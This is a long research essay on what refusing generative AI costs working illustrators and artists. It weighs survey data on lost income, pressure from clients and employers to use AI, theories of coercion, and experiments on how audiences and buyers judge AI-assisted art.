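Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* covers a report of the same name that the photographers' association published with bodies for illustrators, authors, musicians and performers. The report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but they chose to respond and may not represent their professions. The five bodies also wrote it to persuade the British government to protect creators' rights. The report is good evidence of how widespread the grievance is, but it doesn't reliably measure what share of artists have lost income.

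The largest survey of artists comes from the Freelance League of Japan. It collected 24,991 responses, 54.2% of them from illustrators, according to Amber V in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. While 88.6% saw AI as a serious threat to their livelihood, only about 12% said it had already reduced their earnings. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3% of respondents had lost between a tenth and a half of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. Those affected said clients wanted shorter deadlines and lower fees, and often required them to use AI tools.

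The 12% figure may be too high for Japan at the time if worried artists were the most likely to respond. But a later, much smaller survey found a higher figure. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 creators in March and April 2026. Of these, 22% said AI had reduced their income, 9% said it had raised it, and 49% reported no change. The most common explanation for lost income was that clients had replaced orders with AI (40%), while 24% cited competitors' use of AI. The two samples are too different to prove that conditions worsened between the surveys.

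### Evidence against a collapse

National statistics through 2024 don't show AI cutting deeply into artists' pay. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by Makridis for the polling firm Gallup, compares artistic occupations whose tasks overlap a lot with AI's abilities with those whose tasks overlap little. Earnings in the two groups followed similar paths from 2017 to 2024. Some of the high-overlap occupations had weaker employment growth in 2023, but the differences were modest.

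The main problem with applying this to illustrators is the measure of exposure, which estimates how much of a job large language models could do or help with. Composers score about 0.70 and dancers about 0.04. Because these models mainly process text, the measure is reasonable for text and planning, but an image generator threatens a cover painter for different reasons. Payroll data also miss most freelancers, so Makridis also used census data on individual workers, in which artists' hours rose more clearly than their earnings. Makridis suggests that the tools may lead artists to try more versions of each piece before anyone pays them more for it. Ines would be in this position if she worked evenings to keep her income steady. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis warns against taking the results as reassurance, since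 hiring and contracts may change before wages do.

More recent employment data look worse. The data journalist Joseph Politano counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative and media industries over four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year, with some of the steepest losses in graphic design and publishing. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, blames AI, but the count doesn't distinguish losses caused by AI from those caused by higher interest rates, cutbacks in film and television or the long decline of print. Performing arts and museums added jobs, which is consistent with AI causing the losses elsewhere, but recovery from the pandemic could also explain those gains.

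Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. However, the first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from Revelio Labs, a data company, because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source could easily account for the difference of 800 postings.

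Even if the rise in job postings is real, little of it went to artists who refuse to use AI. The share of creative job postings that explicitly asked for AI skills went from 10% to 15%, or from about 1,050 postings to 1,700. Postings that didn't ask for them rose only from about 9,450 to 9,600, though they still made up 85% of the total. Larger employers asked for AI skills more than twice as often as small businesses did.

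### Where refusing costs most

Refusing to use generative AI costs artists income when they lose work to artists who use it. This mostly happens when buyers want something quick and acceptable and don't mind how the artist made it.

Generic icons, simple designs and social media posts fit this description. Some of the professionals Adobe studied did fewer social media pieces because clients now generated their own, so even artists who adopt AI can't always keep this work. Stock pictures without people also fit. Goldberg and Lam found that artists who didn't use AI fared better with pictures of people, perhaps because real models can sign the legal releases that buyers need. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*, a survey of 1,500 illustrators, found that children's publishing still looked strong and that private commissions and convention sales were still good sources of income.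 Buyers in these markets are more likely to care who drew the picture.

How artists are paid also makes a difference. Working slowly may annoy a salaried designer's manager, but it reduces a freelancer's income that month. A survey by the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration, at Queen Mary University of London, found that AI disproportionately hurt freelancers and self-employed creative workers, although its respondents had also chosen to take part. The 2025 survey found a similar split among illustrators, with median earnings rising for full-timers in the US and UK and falling for part-timers, who may have fewer regular clients.

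Refusing to use generative AI probably does serious harm to beginners' careers, though the evidence is indirect. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Many illustrators build their portfolios with such small jobs. The research also found that novices lost work in fields where skilled workers gained, but its example was machine learning, so the finding may not apply to art. Beginners who refuse also compete with other beginners who have few doubts about the tools. In Adobe's survey of people training for creative careers, 77% called generative AI extremely or very important to their future.

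Established artists may lose more money, as the best-rated freelancers on Upwork did, but they are more likely to have savings and clients who want their particular style. Using AI might even put off their remaining clients. A newcomer has no such clients, and a publisher who has never heard of her can judge her on little besides her price, her speed and a few sample pictures.

Comic artists were among the artists safest from losing work to AI in 2022, but newer image models can keep a character consistent from picture to picture, so comic artists are probably less safe now.

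## Demands from clients and employers

When a faster rival pushes down the fee for a book cover, Ines can go on painting by hand for as long as she can live on the money. But if the publisher asks her to generate the first draft, or sends her a generated fox to copy, refusing may end the job instead of just making it less profitable. She can argue with a publisher, though, which she can't do with a market, and some publishers use their control over pay to keep AI out.

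### Who encourages AI and who forbids it

Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked directly about demands from clients and employers in their survey of 378 visual artists, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026. They recruited 35 respondents through flyers at a convention for professional artists and through artists they trusted. The other 343 answered invitations that spread from the first author's contacts across Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram, and had to send evidence such as a portfolio before they received a personal link. Respondents received no payment. Anyone who had ever earned income from visual art could take part, but it was the main source of income for three-quarters of respondents. Most were in the United States (218), with 80 in Europe and 38 in Canada.

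The portfolio check kept out impostors, but it didn't make the respondents typical of artists. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong complaints and put off people with none. Of the respondents, 92% strongly disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. (The 99% dislike and 85% refusal that *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* cites almost certainly come from the same survey, so they aren't separate evidence.) These percentages are poor estimates for artists in general. Comparisons between respondents are more useful, since artists who dislike AI equally can still describe very different employers.

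About a third of respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged AI use, about a third said they discouraged it, and 32% said neither. Some chose "neither" because their clients disagreed with each other. One illustrator's publishing clients discouraged AI and enforced the rule strictly, while advertising clients were more lenient. More than a third of respondents therefore probably have at least one client or superior who encourages AI use.

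Artists who reported being encouraged to use AI tended to have formal jobs, while most of those who reported being discouraged from using it were freelancers or dealt directly with clients. Jiang and colleagues draw this pattern from written comments and give no percentages. Freelancers produce part of the pattern themselves, because one who objects to AI can gradually replace her clients with people who agree with her, while an employee usually has to change jobs to get a different boss.

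Respondents mentioned copyright, quality, reputation and confidentiality agreements as clients' reasons for forbidding AI. Clients seldom forbid it out of concern for the artists in the training data. *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a January 2025 US Copyright Office report, which concluded that prompting alone doesn't make someone the author of the resulting picture. A publisher that wants to own the copyright in its cover therefore has a good reason to insist that the artist not use AI.

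A contract that forbids AI is worth money to an artist who would have refused to use it anyway. If the client can enforce the rule, her rivals gain nothing from being able to generate a draft, and they compete with her on painting alone. But she benefits only as long as the client has reasons to keep the rule. A publisher may drop it without asking her once its lawyers are comfortable with a licensed model. She can also break the rule by accident, for example by widening a scanned painting with a generative setting turned on. The same contract shuts out an illustrator who has lost much of the use of her hands and can only work with a generator.

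### Orders to use it

Employers who push AI usually do so for speed. A media and marketing worker told Jiang and colleagues about a former boss who said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". The boss still told departments to use it after every one that tried it had reported that it did some things fine and others much worse. An animator described AI as encouraged "to the point that it feels mandatory". No one in these examples names a penalty for refusing, so employees have to guess how much trouble it would cause, and cautious people with financial obligations are likely to expect a lot.

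Several respondents described friction with managers. One illustrator and animator wrote that the two sides disagreed completely and often avoided the topic to keep the peace. To one art director, only the chief executive and the staff immediately below him seemed to like generative AI. Where that is true, a manager who tells an artist to use it may dislike it as much as the artist does, and arguing with that manager won't achieve much.

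In the survey, 57% of artists also said that AI had reduced their individual bargaining power, while 6% said it had increased it. A union contract can limit what an employer may ask for, but only 43 respondents belonged to a union or similar body, while 137 worked in a field that had one. Artists are in a better position when AI does their kind of work badly. In *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026), a report for Singapore's *Straits Times*, a voice artist said that the Malaysian market for Malay speakers was still unaffected, partly because AI models confuse Malay with Indonesian. English-language voice artists in Malaysia reported losing over half their work.

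Many artists under pressure refuse to use AI. About a third of survey respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged it, and 15% of all respondents had ever used it at work. Even if all of those users were in the encouraged third, more than half of that third would never have used AI at work. This doesn't prove that refusing is easy, because "encouragement" covers anything from a mild suggestion to a threat, and artists who gave in and stopped minding had little reason to fill in the survey.

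Azmi's main subject, the Malaysian illustrator Ain Moses, did what her employer wanted for a while. At university her lecturers mentioned generative AI mostly to warn students against using it for assignments, and she thought the tools were poor. After graduating in graphic design in 2025, she joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator but "ended up becoming a prompt editor", typing instructions into a generator until it produced the picture the publisher needed. Millions of people saw her account of this on Instagram. According to SmarterArticles, she resigned, and the attention brought her a storybook commission from a client in Seattle and character designs for a theme park in Los Angeles. Very few illustrators who leave over AI will have that much publicity to help them find work.

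Artists with a wider range of occupations use the tools much more than Jiang's respondents do. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, based at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 graduates of American arts and design courses in late 2025. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents were sceptical about generative AI and 52% already used it professionally, so at least 42% were sceptical users. Respondents' doubts included copyright, privacy and the environment, but some of these users may only have thought that the tools' output was bad.

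The makeup of the sample helps explain why 52% of these graduates used AI, compared with 15% in Jiang's survey. The graduates included architects and other heavy users of digital software, and they were not recruited through illustrators' social media accounts. Illustrators were warier of AI than the others.

Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) reports that one artist in the film who hesitated about using the technology was told to "get over it". But the film also suggests that people who can "afford the risk" are more likely to adopt AI, and Joanna Woronkowicz, who led the research article, asks "who has the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful". A creative director describes an advertising agency with an employee whose whole job is to follow the tools and teach colleagues. If Woronkowicz is right, AI use is not a reliable sign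 of desperation. A freelancer willing to use AI to keep a client may not have a free week to learn the software, while a financially secure agency designer may use it on full pay without being pressured.

### Generated pictures in the brief

Freelancers may never be told to use a generator, but they often receive pictures that a client has made with one. The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, asked about this in a survey of 549 illustrators published in autumn 2026. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) quotes the association's conclusion that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". The figures below come from a summary of The Bookseller's story in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

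| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Losing a job because the client chose AI | 46% |
| A request to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
| Pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
| Pressure to deliver sooner | 27% |

The survey's figures are probably too high for British illustrators as a whole, perhaps by a lot, because illustrators chose whether to answer. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators told them that it would use the results in campaigning and in talks with the government. Before asking about their own experience, it listed changing briefs, reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in commissions as effects that some illustrators were already seeing. It also invited illustrators whom AI hadn't affected, but they had less reason to spend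 ten minutes on the form.

The share of illustrators who reported ever having lost a job to AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, the "almost half" in Ocula's headline. Some increase was likely even if clients had replaced illustrators at a steady rate, because an illustrator who had lost a job to AI by 2025 could still report it in 2026. The share also doesn't measure how much work illustrators lost. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the previous year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The association cautioned against blaming AI for everything, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

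Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported losses, compared with 36% of the rest. The survey can't separate discrimination from other explanations, such as the kinds of commission these illustrators do. In a sample studied by Jiang and colleagues, two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. The researchers argue that art may be easier to enter than salaried office work for people whom employers treat badly. If they are right, artists with fewer other ways to earn a living are more exposed to clients' demands.

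Reports describe the 36% differently. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, written for a Brazilian comics site, says that clients hired these illustrators to copy AI-generated art. 新京报 describes requests to copy, alter or redraw it, which the illustrators may not have accepted. This broader wording is more detailed and probably closer to the survey's question. Under either description, at least 26% of respondents (62% minus 36%) had received generated pictures in a brief without ever getting such a request.

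Some clients ask artists to work from generated images. A 3D artist in Jiang's survey avoids image generators but has had to "springboard off" pictures that clients had generated. In the arts alumni film, a client asked an artist to recreate a generated reference image in her own style. Corrêa de Brito reports that some of the comics artists in the British survey had redrawn or refined generated art, and that others had lost work to it.

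A publisher can also forbid AI in the finished cover and still send the artist an AI-generated mood board. This is consistent if the publisher is worried about who will own the cover. But Ines, who is worried about the training data, may find it odd to sign a promise not to use AI and then receive AI-generated images from the publisher.

### Deadlines that rule out a method

Clients can also push artists towards AI without mentioning it, by expecting faster work. About a third of Jiang's respondents said that clients or employers now expected tasks to take less time, and 65% had seen no change. The 27% in the British survey is close to Jiang's one third, though the questions differed.

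How much a shorter deadline limits an artist depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a cover takes Ines ten eight-hour days, or 80 hours. If the publisher wants it in seven days, she has to work more than 11 hours a day, which is miserable but possible. To finish in four days, she would have to work 20 hours a day, so the publisher has ruled out her usual way of painting, whether or not anyone there realized it. An illustrator who works in loose ink and wash might meet the same deadline easily. Ines could paint more simply, and many clients wouldn't mind, but then the deadline would have changed her art even though she kept her rule.

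Short deadlines also make it difficult to know whom to blame when an artist uses generative AI. A publisher that says "use Midjourney" is responsible for that request, but one that asks for a cover by Friday can say, perhaps sincerely, that it left the method to the artist. It may have shortened the schedule because a printer moved a date. The publisher is more responsible if it knows that nobody could paint the cover by hand in that time, or if it based the schedule on how quickly other artists deliver generated covers.

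### Redrawing a picture the client generated

When Ines copies a client's generated fox, she isn't using AI, at least if using AI means getting software to produce a picture. She pays nothing to a model's maker and could truthfully tell an interviewer that she has never opened an image generator. But the interviewer would feel misled if they later saw the client's picture next to her painting. So whether she uses AI is not quite what matters to her. Her reasons for refusing the tools apply to some of these jobs and not to others.

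The client has already generated the picture and pays Ines's fee, so she contributes nothing directly to the company that trained the model without consent. But she benefits from a composition that came out of other people's work. Her willingness to take the job may also slightly encourage the use of generators in the future, since clients have more reason to start with one if they know a human will tidy up the result.

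Clients were sending illustrators pictures they had no permission to use long before AI image generators existed. A mood board was typically a collection of other artists' paintings, film stills and magazine photographs, and few illustrators thought that looking at one made them complicit in anything. If that was acceptable, an AI-made mood board can't be much worse on grounds of consent. But an illustrator could recognise the artists on the old boards, and so avoid copying them too closely or tell the client to hire one of them. A generated picture doesn't come with the names of the artists it resembles. If the model has produced a near-copy of somebody's painting, the illustrator may repeat it by hand and sign it without knowing.

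Solidarity leads to a different judgement about repair jobs, in which the artist corrects the generated file itself. Suppose the publisher generates the fox instead of commissioning a cover, then pays an illustrator a small fee to remove an extra leg. The illustrator again never uses a generator, but makes it practical for the publisher to do without a cover painter. Redrawing the fox from scratch at least gives someone most of a painter's work, though the client may use the generated draft as an excuse not to pay for sketches. Refusing the repair won't get a painter hired, and the publisher can probably find someone else quickly. Still, an artist who refuses to generate covers because it harms other painters should be at least as uncomfortable repairing generated ones.

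A client who supplied the generated picture knows where it came from, so the artist isn't hiding its origin from them, but readers and print buyers don't know. If Ines sells prints of the fox as her own invention, she misleads them about who, or what, came up with the composition. She could say the fox was "painted by hand from a generated reference", although this would presumably put off some buyers.

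In practice, an artist can often avoid settling this. Ines can ask the client what it liked about the generated fox, write down "low light, fox looking back, lots of fog", close the file and begin her own sketches. This works well when the picture is only a way for someone who can't draw to explain an idea, but badly when an editor has already shown it to the sales department and everyone there wants that fox.

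### Choosing under threat

An illustrator who generates drafts with AI because she thinks her manager might otherwise dismiss her may say that she had no choice, but she literally did, because she could have refused and waited to see what happened. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses people who throw their cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. Nobody would willingly do this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to survive. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the person chooses them at the time. In this sense, the illustrator's decision is her own.

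If an illustrator generates drafts under threat, that isn't evidence that she approves of the tool, just as throwing cargo overboard in a storm isn't evidence that a merchant thought it worthless. This weakens the charge that she endorses how the tool's makers trained it. The 52% of arts graduates who use AI professionally also can't be counted as its supporters, since many of them must be sceptical of it.

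Whether the manager coerced her is a separate question that depends on what she could otherwise have expected. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) instead compares the proposal with what the person has a right to, and also requires that the person have no reasonable alternative to giving in.

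If a new client offers Ines a cover on condition that she generates it with AI, that counts as an offer on both Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts, because refusing leaves her where she was. This holds even if her rent is due and she wouldn't feel free to refuse. The case is harder to classify when a publisher has sent her a cover every month for ten years and now says she will get the next one only if she generates it. She had good reason to expect that cover, so for Nozick the publisher may be threatening her. But it never promised her one, so she probably had no right to it, and on Wertheimer's account the publisher is only driving a hard bargain. She could still understandably feel bullied, because she has lost something she reasonably relied on, even if nobody owed it to her.

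Employees usually have a better case than freelancers for refusing to use generative AI, because they have an agreement to point to. If a publisher hires someone to draw and then tells her to write prompts or leave, it threatens to take away a job that it gave her on other terms. Employers can reply that they have always changed how staff work. Retouchers trained with airbrushes had to learn Photoshop, for example, and few people called that coercion. The comparison is fair for an illustrator who merely prefers drawing, but less fair for one who believes that generative AI wrongs other artists, since retouchers had no such complaint about Photoshop. Employers can't excuse staff from every task they object to, but they can often give this one to someone who doesn't mind.

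Under Wertheimer's second condition, the same demand could coerce one employee but not another, depending on whether they have a reasonable alternative. A senior designer with savings and many contacts has one, while a 25-year-old in Malaysia may not. Azmi reports that the occupational group covering creative work, advertising, marketing and public relations had 1,087 recorded job losses for every 1,000 workers between 2022 and 2025. The number can exceed 1,000 because some people lost more than one job. Nobody has established how many of those losses AI caused, but a young illustrator deciding whether to defy her manager only needs to know how hard it would be to find another job.

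Employers can also avoid the problem by asking for AI skills in job adverts. Adobe found that American job postings for creative work became more explicit about AI skills within six months. An artist who takes such a job can't complain later that the employer changed it, even if it was the only one they could get. As these adverts become common, fewer artists will be able to say that a particular employer forced them to use AI, and they will have to object to the kinds of jobs available instead.

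## How peers, buyers and audiences judge artists who use AI

An illustrator who uses AI to generate her drafts to keep a client may lose standing with everyone else who finds out. The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, esteem or pay that follows when an artist says she used AI. A related effect, the human-made premium, benefits artists who refuse to use it.

Many experiments measure only the gap between ratings of work labelled as AI-made and work labelled as human-made. That gap can come from a penalty for AI work or a premium for human work, and researchers need ratings of unlabelled work to tell which. Suppose viewers give an unlabelled picture 6 out of 10. If they give it 5 when told that AI made it and 6 when told that a person did, AI work is penalised. If they give it 6 and 7, human work gets a premium. A 2023 study by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, described by MIT Sloan, found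 a premium. Naming the source raised people's opinion of human work and left their opinion of AI work unchanged.

If buyers mainly pay extra for art they believe was made without AI, rather than paying less for art made with it, an artist who admits to using AI loses little, and one who refuses to use it can gain a lot by being believed. If buyers only pay less for art made with AI, artists who refuse to use it earn no more than those who say nothing about their methods.

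People's opinion of a picture can differ from their opinion of the artist who made it. A publisher may love a cover and still think less of the illustrator for using AI to make it.

### The same picture under two labels

Psychologists usually test these judgements by keeping the picture the same and changing what they tell people about its maker. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled 30 AI-generated pictures as human or AI work. About 150 people took part in each of two studies, according to The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated*. Participants rated the pictures labelled as human work higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The label's effect on liking and beauty varied with how much story and effort they saw in a picture.

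*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton and colleagues, 2023) used 28 pictures. According to Columbia Business School, half were lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and half were generated to resemble them. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could, but they still rated pictures lower under an AI label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that this bias persisted when AI had only assisted a human artist, though viewers gave the artist more credit if they had first considered art that AI made alone. People might therefore think less of Ines's cover if she disclosed that two centimetres of its sky were generated, but the effect might be smaller if she first showed them a fully generated cover.

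PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes the third study from that year, a set of four experiments by Millet and colleagues. People found art labelled as AI-made less creative, felt less awe at it, and said they would be less likely to buy a poster with that label. The bias was stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative.

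de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived the art and on how much they liked it. The effect on how much meaning they found in it was moderate. The results differed widely between studies and varied with viewers' age and the style of the art, so de Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. He searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, which means that nearly all the evidence predates the image models that artists compete with now.

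Viewers seem less forgiving of AI when the art already means something to them. For the Scientific American article *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name a favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more. People may not predict their own reactions to such an unlikely scenario well.

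Béchard and Kreiman also asked whether people who use AI to make art are artists. Only 13% said yes without conditions, but another 42% said yes if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Most of the public may therefore accept an illustrator who directs the software closely, a more lenient view than that of most professionals surveyed by Jiang and colleagues.

### When nobody names the maker

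Most pictures have no reliable label showing whether AI made them, so viewers guess. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a test run by the blog Astral Codex Ten in late 2024, in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 human-made pictures from 26 AI-generated ones. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Respondents also named a favourite picture, which they judged to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. This gap appeared for all 50 pictures, including the AI-made ones. Respondents who disliked AI art most were less likely than its admirers to choose an AI-made favourite (47% against 60%), but in every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of respondents chose an AI-made picture that they believed a person had made.

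People may assume that a picture that moves them was made by a person, or they may enjoy a picture more once they have decided that a person made it. The result could also come from the order of the questions, since respondents named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures and may have chosen from those they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore checked a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, participants were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it.

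Readers of one blog aren't typical art buyers, and people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, presumably choosing some of their best. Even so, the result is awkward for artists who refuse to use AI. People tend to assume that a human made the pictures they love, and are more likely to attribute pictures that don't move them to AI, even when they're wrong.

### What buyers pay

People readily say they would pay more for human work, as 72.9% of 70 students did in *Struggle Premium* (2026). ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) announced similar findings in June 2026. It was illustrated with an AI-generated cartoon of two of the researchers, which took "a minute or two" to make and which an illustrator might once have been hired to draw.

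Experiments with real money have mostly found a much smaller premium, or none. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the others knew that ChatGPT had. Readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest. The researchers drew a price at random and charged it to readers who had offered at least that much, so nobody gained by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

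Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought AI had written it. With a gap of that size, a random reader who thought a human had written it would give a higher rating than a random reader who thought AI had about 58% of the time. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money to read the ending, about 18 cents, with a difference of 0.2 cents. They also offered to do nearly the same amount of dull transcription work to read it.

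Afterwards, 36.6% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Nearly two-thirds of them gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, again showing a commitment to solidarity. Yet among people who held this view, those who knew the story was AI-written offered about as much as those who believed Brown had written it.

Readers halfway through a story mostly want to know how it ends, so their offers are weak evidence of which story they would have chosen to start. Abel and Johnson also point out that nobody else saw the offers, while in ordinary life people may buy human work partly to show others what they value. A print on a living-room wall can serve that purpose, unlike the second half of an anonymous story.

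In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested what players would pay for small computer games designed by people or by AI. Across three studies with 1,025 people, some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent and others paid to play them, while AI designed some of the games by itself. In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for a game that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one that a person had designed. In the second study, players rated professional creatives' games above those of amateurs but below the AI's.

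Telling players who had designed each game made no detectable difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents when players didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Players had noticed the information, because they later remembered it correctly for 92.8% of the games.

This is good evidence that players don't pay more just because a person had the ideas. It is weaker evidence against a premium for human-made games, because all the games were made with AI. For a "human" game, players were told that another participant had worked with an AI. An artist like Ines, who refuses to use AI, sells something different, and her buyers may care about the very work that the coding agent did in these games.

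Results for pictures conflict. The auction experiments that McGurk and Khachaturov cite found that even slight AI involvement steeply cut the value of an artwork. But a 2025 laboratory study by Lane, Pickard and Walker is subtitled "Consumer indifference between human and AI production", according to *Valuing AI Art* (2026). *Valuing AI Art* sets out the plan for a larger experiment, in which bidders would have £12 to spend on small art prints or on mugs printed with haiku, and would know whether AI or a person had produced the design. The researchers predicted lower bids for the AI versions.

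Artists' disapproval doesn't necessarily stop expensive sales. In early 2025, a Christie's auction devoted to AI art made $728,784 despite artists' protests. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) attributes this partly to the auction house presenting AI art in a surprisingly traditional way. The sale also included work by named artists who were open about their methods, unlike the anonymous makers of AI-generated book covers.

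### Judging the person

Evidence of a penalty is more consistent when people judge the artist. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether admitting to AI use lowers trust, in tasks ranging from communications to art. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

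People trusted AI users less even when the users said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. People who often used AI themselves also lost trust. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the use. The dilemma in the title is that disclosing AI use lowers trust, but staying silent risks a larger drop if someone else reveals it.

A 20% drop in trust doesn't imply a 20% drop in fees. A client who has worked with an illustrator for ten years has plenty of other evidence about her, so learning that she uses AI may not change the client's mind much. A new client has little else to go on, so beginners probably have the most to lose by disclosing their use of AI.

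*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, people expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, people did judge those who got help from AI more harshly in these ways. Artists have long used assistants, reference photographs and tracing. If the findings apply to them, people would object more to an artist's use of AI than to these other kinds of help.

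The third experiment tested whether these opinions affected decisions. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), a poster on the same project, reports that participants chose whom to hire, with money depending on the choice. People who didn't use AI hired AI users less often. In the last experiment, with about 1,000 people, the penalty disappeared when AI suited the task, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

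Based on that finding, a retoucher might admit to using AI noise reduction without much harm, since most clients would think software is the right tool for cleaning up a scan. An illustrator who admits to using a generated underpainting would be in a worse position, because composition is a large part of what the client hired her for.

### Where nearly everyone uses it

The penalty might be a temporary reaction to something unfamiliar. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested this at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participating engineers used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said the code's author had used AI, and whether the author was junior or senior.

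Admitting to AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (−0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance), but reviewers thought less of identical code if a junior engineer had supposedly written it. Gai and colleagues' earlier study at a Chinese technology company found a penalty for AI use of 0.31 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, and the penalty among those who had was 0.02.

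Most of Butler's team work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and benefits if admitting to using them is harmless. The researchers didn't highlight the note or check whether reviewers saw it, so some may have missed it. At least some did read it, since reviewers brought up AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the note and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

Art could follow the same course. More than half of the arts graduates surveyed in late 2025 used generative AI professionally. If use alone removes the penalty, the penalty should shrink first in advertising and design. The pooled studies of labelled art also found that the bias varies with age, which de Rooij takes as a sign of generational change.

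One reason to expect a slower change in illustration is that buyers of art may care a lot about who made it, while software users rarely care who wrote the code. Research at the University of Kent found that people criticised AI use far less for technical tasks such as coding than for social tasks that bind people together. A commissioned portrait of someone's late father is closer to a social task.

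The other reason is that the engineers who rated AI users lower thought them less competent, and familiarity with the tools can correct that impression. Many artists object because companies trained the models without consent or because colleagues are losing work. An artist could use Midjourney every day for a year without learning anything that answers either complaint, though she might well stop thinking about them.

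If the penalty did fade, refusing to use AI would cost artists more. In the invented example of Ines, refusing costs her 4,500 dollars a year, a figure that allows for the clients she might lose if she used AI and someone exposed her. If clients no longer minded, the cost would rise to 6,000 dollars. If buyers also stopped paying extra for hand-painted work, it would rise to 8,000 dollars, the full amount she could gain by using AI.

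### What creative professionals told Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, published interviews with 125 creative professionals. Claude conducted the interviews in written conversations of 10 to 15 minutes, and human researchers analysed the transcripts with the help of other AI tools. About 48% of the participants were writers, and only about 26 people (21%) were visual artists.

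Of the 125, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. But 70% mentioned trying to manage how peers would judge them for using it. One map artist didn't want their business "so heavily tied to AI and the stigma that surrounds it".

Anthropic sells the kind of tool it was asking about, and people may be politer about AI when an AI interviews them. The sample is a larger problem. Anthropic recruited participants on websites where people do small online tasks for pay, and 97% said AI saved them time, so hardly any can have been artists who refuse to use it. The interviews are therefore useful for learning what users worry about, but not for estimating how many artists use AI or approve of it.

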